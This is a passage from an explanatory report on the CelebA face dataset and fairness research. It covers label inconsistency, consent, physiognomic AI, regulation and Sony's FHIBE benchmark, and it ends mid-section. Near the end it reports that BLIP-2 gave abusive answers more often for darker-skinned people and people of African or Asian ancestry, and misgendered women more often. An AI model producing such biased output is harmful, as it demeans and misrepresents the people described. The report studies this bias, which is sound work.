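Keyes found the same confusion between consistency and accuracy in 12 studies that used gender recognition software, mostly to analyse social media. One study justified using the software by reporting an average confidence of 95%. Another compared the software's answers with how Twitter users described themselves. Of the 2,433 people who used words such as "wife" or "mother", the software classified 82% as female, and of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dude", it classified 86% as male. Some mismatches may come from profile pictures that show somebody else, but the software's confidence is clearly a poor guide to whether its answers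 match people's own descriptions.

### Racial categories that differ between datasets

CelebA has no label for race, so researchers comparing racial groups often use UTKFace or FairFace. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether racial categories are consistent across such datasets. They chose four datasets with the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, or equivalents. They trained a classifier on each, so that it would learn how that dataset's makers assigned race, and tested it on all four. The table shows how often each classifier matched the labels.

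| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

On average, the classifiers matched 87.5% of the labels in their own dataset and 77.6% of the labels in the others. Random guessing among four categories would match about 25%, so the datasets' categories are similar but not interchangeable.

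Their makers may have applied different rules, or the datasets may simply contain different kinds of faces. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement by Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

Here P̄ is how often pairs of classifiers agree and P̄<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance, so κ is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

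Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset usually agreed with each other more than those trained on different datasets, even though the classifiers trained on parts had only a third as much data. On FairFace's pictures, for example, the average κ was 0.60 for classifiers from the same dataset and 0.55 for classifiers from different datasets. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. But the difference is small, and pictures in one dataset may share a photographic style, so the experiment does not fully rule out the other explanation.

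A further test showed whom the categories fit badly. Khan and Fu collected 298 faces from eight ethnic groups and compared the four classifiers' answers:

| Ethnic group | Number of faces | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

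Although the samples are small, the differences are large. Khan and Fu think the datasets encode a stereotype of each race. The classifiers agreed about the race of Gambians but often disagreed about that of Ethiopians, perhaps because many of the Black people in the datasets are Americans with West or Central African ancestry. A dataset could therefore have equal numbers of faces in every racial category and still contain hardly any East Africans. The four categories also have no obvious place for Indigenous Americans, people from the Middle East or people of mixed race.

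Such differences can change a fairness result. Suppose a program is wrong about 5% of the people labeled White in one dataset and 15% of an equal number labeled South Asian. If another dataset's annotators had put a representative fifth of each group in the other category, the error rates would be 7% and 13%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6 without any change to the program.

Users often cannot find out how a dataset's makers assigned race or gender. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases. Every image had a gender label in 33 of them, and a race label as well in 15. The documentation explained where the categories came from or how annotators applied them for only six of the 15 sets of race labels and four of the 33 sets of gender labels.

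Some face databases labelled people in odd ways. PubFig had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for "female" or "attractive man". The makers of MORPH found 33 people with inconsistent race labels. They settled some cases by majority or by looking at the pictures together, and labelled other people, such as those of mixed race, "Other".

Only two databases came with a justification for their gender categories. One was the *Gender Shades* set of parliamentary portraits, which Buolamwini and Gebru gave binary labels because the products they were auditing used binary labels.

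### Labels as perceptions

Defenders of these labels can accept most of this evidence and reply that the labels record perceived attributes, meaning what an observer judges from a picture. Balakrishnan and colleagues took this approach with their generated faces, treating the raters' judgements as correct. Those faces did not belong to real people, so the raters could not get anyone's own gender or race wrong.

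The reply is strongest where harm follows from perception. For example, a guard may follow a shopper because he thinks she is Black, whether or not she identifies as Black. Khan and Fu cite Hanna and colleagues, who argue that researchers cannot ignore racial categories because people are affected by the race others believe them to be. Khan and Fu also accept that measuring a system's fairness in practice requires referring to real groups, however loosely. Buolamwini and Gebru, for instance, needed labels for gender and skin type to show how badly commercial products did on darker-skinned women.

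A perceived attribute depends on who is looking. Khan and Fu cite evidence that observers' own identities affect how they classify other people by race, and note that someone considered Black in the United States may not be in Brazil. If 50 young people in mainland China labelled CelebA, "pale skin" means skin that looked pale to them. A dataset could show such differences by recording how many of several observers gave each answer, but CelebA has only a single yes or no for each attribute of an image.

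Perceived labels also hide some kinds of unfairness. If the annotators and the classifier both mistake a trans man for a woman, the test counts the classifier's answer as correct. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker found such errors only because they used people's own descriptions of their gender. Auditors therefore need self-reported gender to find out whether a product misgenders people, and perceived gender to study discrimination based on looks.

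### The revival of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's character from their appearance. Historians often trace it as an organised discipline to Johann Kaspar Lavater, an 18th-century Swiss theologian. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) argue that computer vision has revived physiognomy, citing researchers and companies that claim to predict criminality, sexuality or political views from faces.

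Employers have also used such software. HireVue, whose automated job interviews millions of people have taken, used facial analysis to help decide whom to hire until it announced in January 2021 that it would stop. There are also consumer versions, such as an app described in an article from McGill University. It analysed a photograph of the writer's face and labelled the writer a "bear" whose square jaw was a sign of long-term commitment.

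The main objection is that faces do not contain the information needed to predict these traits. *Facing Identity* (2024) argues that no biological mechanism explains how facial features could reveal innate traits such as sexuality. A classifier may still do better than chance by picking up differences in grooming, clothing and the pictures people choose to post, but these habits can change from one place or decade to the next.

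Some researchers defend such work as a warning. Researchers at Stanford University who built software to guess sexual orientation said they wanted to expose a threat to privacy. However, Stinson (2021), in *The Dark Past of Algorithms That Associate Appearance and Criminality*, points out that they also presented their results as consistent with a theory about hormones before birth. A warning about privacy doesn't need that theory, only evidence that the software works.

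Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI broadly enough to include much of what researchers do with CelebA. Their definition covers software that infers a person's race, gender or body composition from physical characteristics, and software that ranks people by such traits. They expect critics to object that this groups harmless technologies with harmful ones, and they accept the point. They answer that many ordinary technologies already rely on physiognomic ideas.

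The scientific objection is nevertheless much weaker for most of CelebA's labels than for "criminal", because a photograph can show a smile but not a criminal record. Even "attractive" is a judgement about appearance. The better objection to that label is that it ranks people, and Park and He's audit suggests that it does so by different standards for women and men.

### Demeaning labels

In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) call CelebA's labels "chubby" and "double chin" potentially insulting, and object to "narrow eyes" as a label for Asian people and to "big nose" and "big lips" as labels for many Black people. This is representational harm, which comes from how people are depicted, labelled or ranked, even if nobody denies them anything.

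Raji and Fried do not report how often annotators gave these labels to people of each race. But annotators cannot call a nose big without some idea of a normal one, and CelebA's makers published no standard. If the annotators mostly had one kind of face in mind as normal, the labels would mark other people's faces as different from it.

The best defence of describing faces in detail is that it can be useful, for example to blind people who want to know what someone looks like, but a useful description hardly needs the word "chubby". Fairness researchers would lose little by dropping such labels, since Ramaswamy and colleagues had already classed "big nose" and "big lips" as too inconsistent to use.

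### Faces collected without permission

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together contain 145 million images of 17.7 million people. The makers of early datasets usually photographed volunteers and often documented their consent. FERET, a $6.5 million US government project of the 1990s, produced 14,126 images of 1,199 people in 15 photo sessions over three years.

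In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild took its pictures from the web instead, and many later datasets did the same. The average dataset grew from about 11,000 images in the decade after FERET to 2.6 million after 2014. Collecting pictures online was much cheaper and captured more varied people, poses and lighting. But at that scale, dataset makers could no longer ask everyone for permission.

Some dataset makers, including CelebA's, responded to privacy concerns by collecting only pictures of celebrities and other public figures. But a celebrity who poses at a film premiere has not agreed to let strangers label their face "chubby" or use it to train software, even if they expect people to look at the photographs and comment on them. MMLAB, which distributes CelebA but does not own the images, cannot give that permission on the celebrities' behalf.

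Attempts to make datasets more diverse can intrude further on privacy. The makers of one dataset searched Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager" to add young people to a mostly adult collection. Raji and Fried report that the makers of such datasets rarely obtain even the parents' consent.

Taking a dataset offline does not remove its pictures from circulation. Microsoft's celebrity collection MS-Celeb-1M was no longer available by the time Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues wrote about it in 2020, but RFW, one of the four datasets that Khan and Fu used in 2021, consists of pictures from it. CelebA's pictures have also spread to other datasets, including 30,000 to Face4FairShifts, so copies would remain even if MMLAB deleted a celebrity's photographs.

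Researchers can limit the harm by keeping less of the data they collect. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker also took their Instagram pictures from public posts, but they stored no usernames, deleted the images after the analysis and did not release the dataset. This protected the people in the pictures, but it means nobody else can repeat the test on the same images.

### What companies have withdrawn

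Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotions, gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access to these features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. One reason it gave was the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. It added that experts do not agree on what emotions are, and that the link between expression and emotion varies between regions and groups of people.

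Microsoft stopped selling these features as general-purpose predictions but kept using them in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It also continued to offer customers detection of glasses and blur. The retired features include several of CelebA's usual targets and its usual sensitive attribute, and Microsoft still listed them as retired in June 2026.

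Amazon has kept more of its features. In September 2026, the documentation for its face-analysis service still included beards and emotions, though Amazon notes that it judges only the physical appearance of a face. The service also predicts binary gender, which Amazon says is not designed to categorise anyone's gender identity. Amazon gives the example of a male actor who might be labelled female because he is wearing a long-haired wig and earrings for a role.

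Amazon also treats its gender predictions as predictions of perceived gender. It recommends using them for statistics about large groups, such as the share of a platform's users who are women, and not for decisions about individuals. This avoids showing anyone a wrong label, but the statistics can still be wrong. At the error rates Amazon's service had for women and men in the 2019 test, a platform where half the users are women would appear to have 52% women. The statistics would also count no one as non-binary.

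### What the law restricts

A law on facial recognition may not cover predictions about gender or character, depending on how legislators define the term. Stark and Hutson compare two 2019 bills from Washington State. The bill with industry support defined facial recognition only as identifying a person. The bill backed by civil liberties groups also covered software that analyses a face to determine someone's mood or dangerousness. Stark and Hutson want US lawmakers to go further and ban physiognomic AI through consumer protection, privacy and civil rights law.

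The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for biometric categorisation, or sorting people into categories by data about their bodies. The 2021 draft, which Stark and Hutson quote, gave sex, age and hair colour as example categories, and these cover much of what a CelebA classifier predicts. The final definition excludes categorisation that is a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service.

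Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of systems that categorise individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender, age, hair colour and attractiveness are not on that list. The Act also prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

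The ban on biometric categorisation does not apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, or to some categorisation by law enforcement. An auditor who labels lawfully obtained photographs by race to compare a product's error rates would probably fall under the labelling exception. Systems that infer other sensitive or protected attributes are generally legal but count as high-risk, so their providers must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight, which take effect later than the bans. The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, which would cover most classifiers they train on CelebA.

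## Can researchers use the task without endorsing it?

Researchers can test a method on CelebA without wanting anyone to build software that rates people's looks, and some of them say so. But saying so doesn't control what other people do with the code, the trained models or the task. What the researchers train a classifier to predict matters more, and so does whether their method also trains it to recognise gender.

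### How authors keep their distance

Some authors add a disclaimer. In the ethics statement of NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues write that tasks such as predicting gender or race are "not intended for deployment or endorsement in real-world applications". Two of their seven tests are such tasks, predicting gender on UTKFace and ethnicity on FairFace. The disclaimer covers only demographic predictions, so it does not apply to "wavy hair", their target on CelebA.

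Other authors describe the labels carefully. Park and He treat CelebA's gender labels as "perceived binary categories" and say that their findings do not extend to anyone's gender identity or biological sex. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain in a footnote that "Male" could mean sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. They assume it means expression and point out that none of the three is binary, but they still use the binary labels. Such explanations clarify what the numbers refer to without changing the experiment.

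A third option is to work with harmless attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrate their method with hats and glasses, treating glasses as the sensitive attribute because "it has a clear visual signal". They worried that pictures edited to change someone's gender could reinforce stereotypes. Their main results are still about gender and age. A table of harmless attributes can also give a misleading picture of what a paper tests. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed CelebA results for neckties, sideburns and gray hair, but it also reports averages that include "attractive", "chubby" and every other attribute except "male" and "young".

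Researchers can also avoid images of people. Tan and colleagues included the bird dataset Waterbirds in their benchmark, noting that it "lacks demographic labels but has been widely used in fairness research". They advise against relying on it, because methods that broke the link between birds and backgrounds often failed to help groups of people.

Finally, researchers can refuse part of the task. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues edited faces to see what affected a smile detector, but wrote that they had "chosen not to manipulate images based on the Male attribute".

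Two recent papers depart from all these patterns by presenting the prediction as an exercise. De Felice and colleagues call their story about a biased hiring manager a "hypothetical scenario". In *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) predict "attractive" but concede that its labels may be prejudiced and that their method cannot fix that. They defend the choice by arguing that such labels are "a good stress-test for fairness interventions" because they are unbalanced and subjective.

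Imbalance makes the test more demanding because the method has a large gap to close, but subjective labels only make the result harder to interpret. If a method's predictions differ from labels that were a matter of taste, nobody can tell whether it corrected a prejudice or made a mistake.

### Eight recent papers

The table shows how eight papers from 2025 and 2026 handle the issue.

| Paper | What it studies on CelebA | How it treats the task |
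|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Wavy hair | Disclaimer about predicting gender and race |
| Park and He | Attractive | Careful wording |
| *Attention IoU* | CelebA's attributes in general | Careful wording ("gender expression"); notes the dataset's flaws |
| Liu, Zong and colleagues | Attractive, smiling | Calls "attractive" a stress test |
| De Felice and colleagues | An invented hiring label | Hypothetical scenario |
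| Majumdar and colleagues | Necktie, sideburns, gray hair and others | No comment |
| Huang and colleagues | Hair colour, attractive, big nose | No comment |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | Attractive and others | No comment in the main text |

Five of the eight papers use some device to avoid endorsing the task, and the other three do not discuss whether anyone should predict these attributes. The eight papers are a small, non-random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is. A sample of CelebA papers also leaves out everyone who refused to use CelebA.

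The three papers that do not address this question leave it out in different ways. Majumdar and colleagues stress that their method does not try to predict gender, but their reasons are practical: the law may forbid using such information, and most datasets lack it. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that a model can match its labels and still be unfair if the labels reflect historical bias. This warning would apply equally to a task nobody objects to.

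Huang and colleagues present attribute recognition as useful and already widely used, including in public security. One of the attributes they predict is "big nose", a label that critics consider demeaning. Their paper appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) without an ethics statement, so AAAI evidently did not require papers to print one. If it had, the authors could have added a paragraph like NH-Fair's and run the same experiment.

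### Denton's refusal to edit gender

Denton and colleagues, a team at Google, wanted to know whether a smile detector trained on CelebA reacted to things other than smiles. They edited faces with an image generator G, as Balakrishnan and colleagues later did. For each attribute, such as "young" or "heavy makeup", they worked out which change d to the generator's input numbers z would add it to the face. They then measured how much the change moved the detector's score f on average:

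$$S(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

If an edit leaves the mouth alone, S should be close to zero, but it often wasn't. Making a face look younger or adding makeup or stubble could flip the detector's prediction, even though the expression looked the same. One weakness of this evidence is that only the researchers checked that the expressions had not changed. Some edits also changed unrelated features. For example, adding makeup often altered the hair.

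Denton and colleagues chose smiling because they saw many benign uses for detecting it, such as picking the best shot from a series, and few harmful ones. They distinguished smiling from happiness, which a detector cannot infer from a face without much more evidence. They also warned that some facial analysis is harmful even when its errors are spread evenly across groups, citing gender classification as an example of technology that is easy to abuse.

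They had two reasons for not editing gender. First, CelebA treats gender as binary and as obvious from a picture. Reporting results in those terms, they argued, "implicitly condones the classification of gender into two distinct and opposite categories", which harms people who fit neither. Second, celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit based on the "Male" label would change a set of features that people conventionally read as masculine or feminine, and publishing the pictures could suggest that men and women ought to look like that. They recommended that researchers avoid editing images by gender and change only visible features.

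The paper does not fully follow its own argument, because it reports the detector's errors by the "Male" label:

| Images | Smiles missed | False smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled male | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Labelled not male | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Without lipstick | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| With lipstick | 4.2% | 17.5% |

The first two rows show that the detector missed men's smiles more than twice as often as women's. That is worth knowing, even though the warning about reporting results by binary gender, taken literally, applies to those rows. It is sensible to distinguish measuring a gap with imperfect labels from producing thousands of pictures of what a man or a woman looks like, and the researchers' practice fits this distinction better than their wording does.

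An auditor could have found the problem with missed smiles from visible features alone, without using the "Male" label. The lipstick rows show a gap of 7.1 points between faces with and without lipstick, slightly larger than the 6.2 points between the genders. But to explain who the problem affects, the auditor would have to bring gender back into the analysis by saying that most people wearing lipstick in CelebA are women.

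### The case for separating method and task

Because a fairness method never uses the meaning of its labels, researchers can prove things about it without approving of any task. Shkabrii and colleagues offer a clear example. Their method, FAIRSPLIT, divides a network's features into two sets and lets the classifier use only the set that carries less information about the sensitive attribute. For a network whose last layer just adds up weighted features, they prove that:

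$$\Delta \le c\,B\,\sqrt{K d}\,\sqrt{H}$$

Here Δ is the largest difference in the classifier's average scores between any two groups. K is the number of possible answers, d is the number of features the classifier may use, B is the size of the largest weight in the last layer, and c depends on the sizes of the groups. H measures how strongly the features vary with the group. If every feature has the same average in every group, H is zero, so Δ must be zero too.

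The proof would be the same if the groups were birds on land and birds on water. On CelebA, the bound was 2.4 times the actual gap, so it is loose but still informative. A reader can accept this result and still think nobody should sort people by attractiveness.

There is also some evidence that what a method learns on one task can help on another. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the features for predicting "high cheekbones", froze that choice, and trained a new last layer to predict "young". Across three pretrained networks, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 48% to 61% smaller than with standard training. Both tasks used the same photographs and gender labels, however, so this is a fairly easy kind of transfer. The method's settings transferred less well between datasets. The best weight for the term that makes features independent of the group ranged from 0.3 on the COMPAS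 criminal records to 1.5 on FairFace.

The other argument for separating use from endorsement is that shared tests let researchers compare methods. Tan and colleagues showed that many methods fail to beat well-tuned standard training. They could show this only because they ran all the methods on the same pictures and labels. If every team had chosen its own unobjectionable task, weak methods would have been harder to identify.

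A test on the "attractive" label leaves behind a working program for rating faces, even if the researchers don't endorse rating them. In this respect it differs from a car crash test, which leaves only a wreck and which a defender might cite to show that engineers can run a test without recommending what it involves.

### What other people reuse

Some methods also produce a gender classifier, even when the target is harmless. In a test where the target is hair colour, Huang and colleagues first train a network to recognise gender while failing at hair colour, to find the parts of the picture that reveal gender. They then train a second network to predict both attributes, so the finished model has a separate output for gender. FAIRSPLIT collects information about gender in the set of features that its classifier ignores. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users who need to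 keep such information private to protect the model's parameters.

Researchers routinely build on one another's materials:

- **Pictures and labels:** Lin and colleagues took photographs from CelebA for Face4FairShifts and also used its labels as a reference for their own.
- **Trained models:** Ramaswamy and colleagues downloaded an image generator that someone else had trained on CelebA. Majumdar and colleagues began with a network trained on MS-Celeb-1M, the Microsoft collection that was already offline in 2020.
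- **Code and features:** Shkabrii and colleagues adapted the code of two earlier fairness projects, and for some tests used CelebA features that another team had already computed and released.

The MS-Celeb-1M case shows that models trained on a dataset can remain available after the dataset is withdrawn. Majumdar and colleagues did not need the original photographs because they used a network already trained on them.

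Denton's editing technique had a similar history. In 2020, Ramaswamy and colleagues built on it to do what Denton and colleagues advise against. They wanted pairs of faces with the same target, such as a smile, but opposite gender. Let w<sub>g</sub> be the direction in which a face's gender score rises fastest and w<sub>t</sub> the same for the target, both with length 1. The number b<sub>g</sub> sets the zero point of the gender score. Each face z then gets a partner z′:

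$$z' = z - \frac{2\,(w_g\cdot z + b_g)}{1-(w_g\cdot w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g\cdot w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

The last bracket is the part of the gender direction that does not affect the target score. Moving along it by this amount reverses the sign of the gender score. The researchers made 160,000 such pairs for training, with the reasonable aim of stopping classifiers from using gender as a clue. But they used only glasses in their illustrations because they worried about stereotypes, and researchers still applied the technique to gender despite Denton's advice.

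Researchers also reuse tasks because earlier papers used them. Liu, Zong and colleagues justify predicting "attractive" partly by citing four earlier papers that did so. Ramaswamy and colleagues use "Male" as the sensitive attribute because that is the convention, and Tan and colleagues keep Waterbirds for consistency with earlier work despite their doubts about the dataset. These decisions make sense for teams that want comparable results, but they also add to the precedents that later teams can cite.

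These examples all involve researchers reusing other researchers' work, so they don't show that fairness tests lead companies to sell software that predicts attractiveness or gender. Microsoft withdrew several of the same predictions from general sale in 2022 while academics kept testing them, so research and commercial practice can move in opposite directions.

Still, some authors weaken the claim that the task is only a test. Liu, Zong and colleagues introduce attribute classification as a key part of profiling users on online platforms, and only later describe "attractive" as a stress test. Researchers who cite real applications to explain why their results matter cannot also treat the task as purely academic.

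### Does a fairness test need meaningful labels?

Using CelebA to test fairness is hard to separate from endorsing the task of predicting its labels. If the labels are just columns of ones and zeros, a method that narrows a gap between groups has only reduced a statistical dependence, and calling that fairness is an exaggeration. If the labels stand for something that matters to people, the objections to predicting them also apply to the test.

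For their benchmark, Tan and colleagues chose datasets with demographic labels so that their fairness measures would refer to socially relevant groups, and they recommend that other researchers do the same. Yet in their disclaimer, they set aside the social meaning of the tasks in which a classifier predicts such labels.

The difficulty is less severe than it looks, because the two labels in a fairness test serve different purposes. The sensitive attribute has to be meaningful, because it defines the groups that the classifier might treat unfairly. The target can be trivial, provided that people would be worse off if the classifier got it wrong. Suppose a camera waits until everyone is smiling before it takes a picture. If it misses men's smiles twice as often as women's, men get a worse product. This is unfair in the ordinary sense, though on a small scale, and few people object to the task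 of detecting smiles.

Researchers can answer much of the remaining objection, to the gender labels themselves, by using the labels only to measure results and by stating that the labels record how people look to others. Majumdar and colleagues' method fits this approach because it trains on attributes such as hair and facial features and uses gender only to check the outcome, but methods that need a built-in gender classifier, such as Huang's, do not fit it.

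Software that predicts CelebA's "attractive" label still ranks people by their looks, even if it calls men and women attractive equally often and makes equally many errors about both. Closing the gap between men and women does not make the ranking more acceptable, so a result on this label is best described as a reduction in statistical dependence. Publishing such a result is fine, but the paper's title does not need the word "fair".

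### What a harmless target costs

Harmless targets make weaker tests of fairness. Liu, Zong and colleagues examined the CelebA labels that describe neither a demographic trait nor a part of the face, and found that only "attractive" and "smiling" showed enough bias to be worth correcting. With standard training, the true positive rate differed between men and women by 29.9 points for "attractive" but only 3.6 for "smiling".

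They ruled out more labels than they had to, because they needed labels such as "big nose" to define the groups. Researchers who compare men with women have more choice. "Blond hair" has a large gap, but there are very few blond men to test on. "Eyeglasses" has almost no label errors, but classifiers already identify them so accurately that there is little left to improve.

Researchers can also create a gap by skewing the training set, as Zhang and colleagues did for "smiling". Such a test shows whether a method can stop a model from relying on a correlation of known strength in realistic photographs, which is harder than doing so for birds and backgrounds. It does not show how unfair a normally trained smile detector would be.

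Liu, Zong and colleagues came closer to Denton's advice and defined the groups by visible features. Their method aims for equal true positive rates between faces with and without big lips, arched eyebrows, a big nose, a double chin and a beard. It also narrowed the gap between men and women, from 29.9 to 22.0 points for "attractive" and from 3.6 to 1.7 for "smiling", although it did not try to equalise rates by gender. This is not very surprising, because some of these features, especially beards, are closely tied to gender in CelebA.

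This choice of groups reflects a real concern. The paper cites research which found that facial features such as thick lips and broad noses affected who was sentenced to death. Comparing racial groups as a whole could miss that kind of discrimination. But to study it on CelebA, researchers have to use the labels "big lips" and "big nose", which are insulting and inconsistently applied.

Whatever the target, a team can limit what it releases. Other researchers can compare two methods on the same test pictures if they have each classifier's answer for each picture; they don't need the classifier itself. A team could therefore publish those answers and its code, and keep the trained model private. Anyone who wanted a program that rates faces would then have to train their own, which they could still do because CelebA is free to download for research.

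## Which other datasets could be used, and what are their limits?

Newer datasets fix some of CelebA's problems, but none can replace it in a typical test of a bias mitigation method. The datasets with the best consent practices and the most trustworthy labels are meant for testing finished models, and either they are too small for training or their owners restrict that use. The larger datasets mostly reuse images collected from the web, with labels that still record how annotators perceived the people pictured.

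### FHIBE: recruitment, pay and consent

The most careful replacement is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Everyone shown had to sign a consent form. Most pictures show the whole body in an everyday setting, but Sony AI also supplies versions cropped to the face.

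Sony hired companies that recruit crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) could not take part. The states were probably excluded because of their privacy laws. Invitations had to warn people that others might misuse their pictures, for example in deepfakes.

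Each person could submit up to ten photographs, including old ones. Sony required the companies to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people who supplied pictures was 12 times that. It also told the companies not to reward participants for recruiting others and not to help participants sign up, so that nobody would feel pressured to consent.

The people in the pictures supplied most of the labels, reporting their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hair, and describing what they were doing. Sony asked for pronouns because people usually share them more openly than their gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Annotators added only visible details, such as face outlines and elbow positions. Checkers who disagreed with a self-reported hair type could record their own answer beside it but not replace it. The self-reported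 labels avoid the main objection to CelebA's "Male" label, though nobody can verify them from a picture.

People in the dataset can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. If they do, Sony promises to remove their pictures within 30 days, replace them with similar ones where possible, and tell every user to delete the old version. Sony cannot undo research or software that has already used the pictures.

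FHIBE is now available only through a separate platform, Mozilla Data Collective, according to Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), dated 8 October. Sony ended all earlier licences and required anyone who had downloaded the dataset to delete it and apply again. If users comply, Sony has far more control over copies of FHIBE than MMLAB has over copies of CelebA.

### What FHIBE found about existing models

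Xiang and colleagues did not train anything on FHIBE. They tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces, locating joints and deciding whether two pictures show the same person. For most tasks, they scored each picture and compared the best and worst groups:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{median score of the worst group}}{\text{median score of the best group}}$$

With medians of 0.90 and 0.72, for example, D is 0.2. The comparison included only groups of at least ten people, and it required stronger evidence for each difference as the number of pairs of groups grew. With 100 groups there are 4,950 pairs, so a difference would count only if it would occur by chance no more than about once in 100,000 times. This removes most chance differences but can hide real gaps in small groups.

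The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. Individual models often broke this pattern. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while another, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with the same skin type. ("Men" and "women" here mean people who use he/him and she/her.)

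The disparities were largest between groups defined by several traits at once. This is partly expected, because finer divisions produce more pairs of groups to compare, and the largest difference tends to grow with the number of pairs.

FHIBE's detailed labels also help to explain some gaps:

- Face detectors found women's faces more reliably than men's. For RetinaFace, one cause was baldness, which made faces harder to find.
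- A face-parsing model, which marks the eyes, nose and other parts of a face, did worse on older people, largely because it failed on grey and white beards. Its training pictures came from CelebA, so a shortage of grey-bearded celebrities may be to blame.
- Face verification was less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women.

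These explanations rest on associations in ordinary photographs, so other differences between the groups could contribute.

Xiang and colleagues also tested two general vision-language models, CLIP from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023. CLIP often got a person's gender wrong when their hair did not fit the stereotype, as with men who had long hair. BLIP-2 used the wrong pronouns for women five times as often as for men. When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave abusive answers more often for men, people with darker skin, and people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models were old when the paper appeared, so the results are better evidence of what FHIBE can detect than of how current models behave.

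### What FHIBE cost, and where it falls short

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept 10,318, so each picture in the dataset cost about $30 to collect. At that price, a dataset as large as CelebA would cost about $6 million. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost Sony another $450,000, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project at various times over two to three years.

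Paying people also attracted fraud. The companies offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of strangers. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious pictures. They then searched the web for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14, and removed those too. At the same rate, about 57 of the people they did not check would also have pictures online. Some of these people may well have submitted their own pictures, but others may never have consented.

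FHIBE has few pictures of some groups. When Xiang and colleagues divided people by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine pictures each. If a model is right for 90% of such a group, its measured accuracy on nine pictures has a standard error of 10 percentage points, even if each picture shows a different person. The dataset is also geographically uneven. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4%, or about 450 pictures, come from Europe.

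The labels are not perfect either. When Sony had different companies label the same 70 pictures, their answers on attributes such as hair type and pose overlapped by only 70%. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, consider an overlap of more than 75% generally acceptable. Agreement on the outlines of faces and bodies was above 90%.

FHIBE is also easier than many web datasets, since people usually stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame. On many tasks the models scored higher on FHIBE than on pictures from the web, so a good FHIBE score may overstate how well a model works elsewhere.

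Sony's 2025 rules prohibit training on FHIBE, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. They also prohibit users from predicting gender, race or other sensitive traits from the pictures, and from using the pictures to evaluate software for biometric categorisation. The rules therefore seem to prohibit an audit like *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial gender classifiers, although FHIBE has much better labels for such an audit. Xiang and colleagues' own test of CLIP, in which the model had to assign gender labels, also seems to conflict with the rules unless Sony makes an exception for measuring bias.

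### FACET and Casual Conversations v2

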